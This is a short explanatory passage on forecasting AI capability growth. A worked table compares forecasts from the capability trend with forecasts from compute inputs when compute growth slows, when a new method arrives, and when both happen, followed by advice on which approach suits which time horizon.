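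The example below compares the two approaches over two years, starting from a growth rate of 15 ECI points a year. It assumes that capability grows in proportion to the growth of compute under a given method, and that each change happens at the start of the two years.

| What changes | Forecast from the trend | Forecast from inputs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth halves | 30 points | 15 points | 15 points |
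| A new method doubles the gain from compute | 30 points | 30 points | 60 points |
| Both | 30 points | 15 points | 30 points |

The input forecast is right in the first case, provided the forecaster foresees the slowdown in compute. Both forecasts miss a new method. In the third case, the trend forecast is right only because two breaks cancel out, and the more careful forecaster does worse. Something like this may have happened in 2024, when reasoning arrived as growth in chip sales fell.

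For the next year or so, it is usually better to start from the capability trend, because it includes hidden algorithmic gains. Inputs become more useful over longer periods, especially when contracts, construction plans or laws make it possible to foresee a change in compute. But a forecast from inputs needs capability scores and compute figures for the same models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), which began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the data, found that few records contain both.
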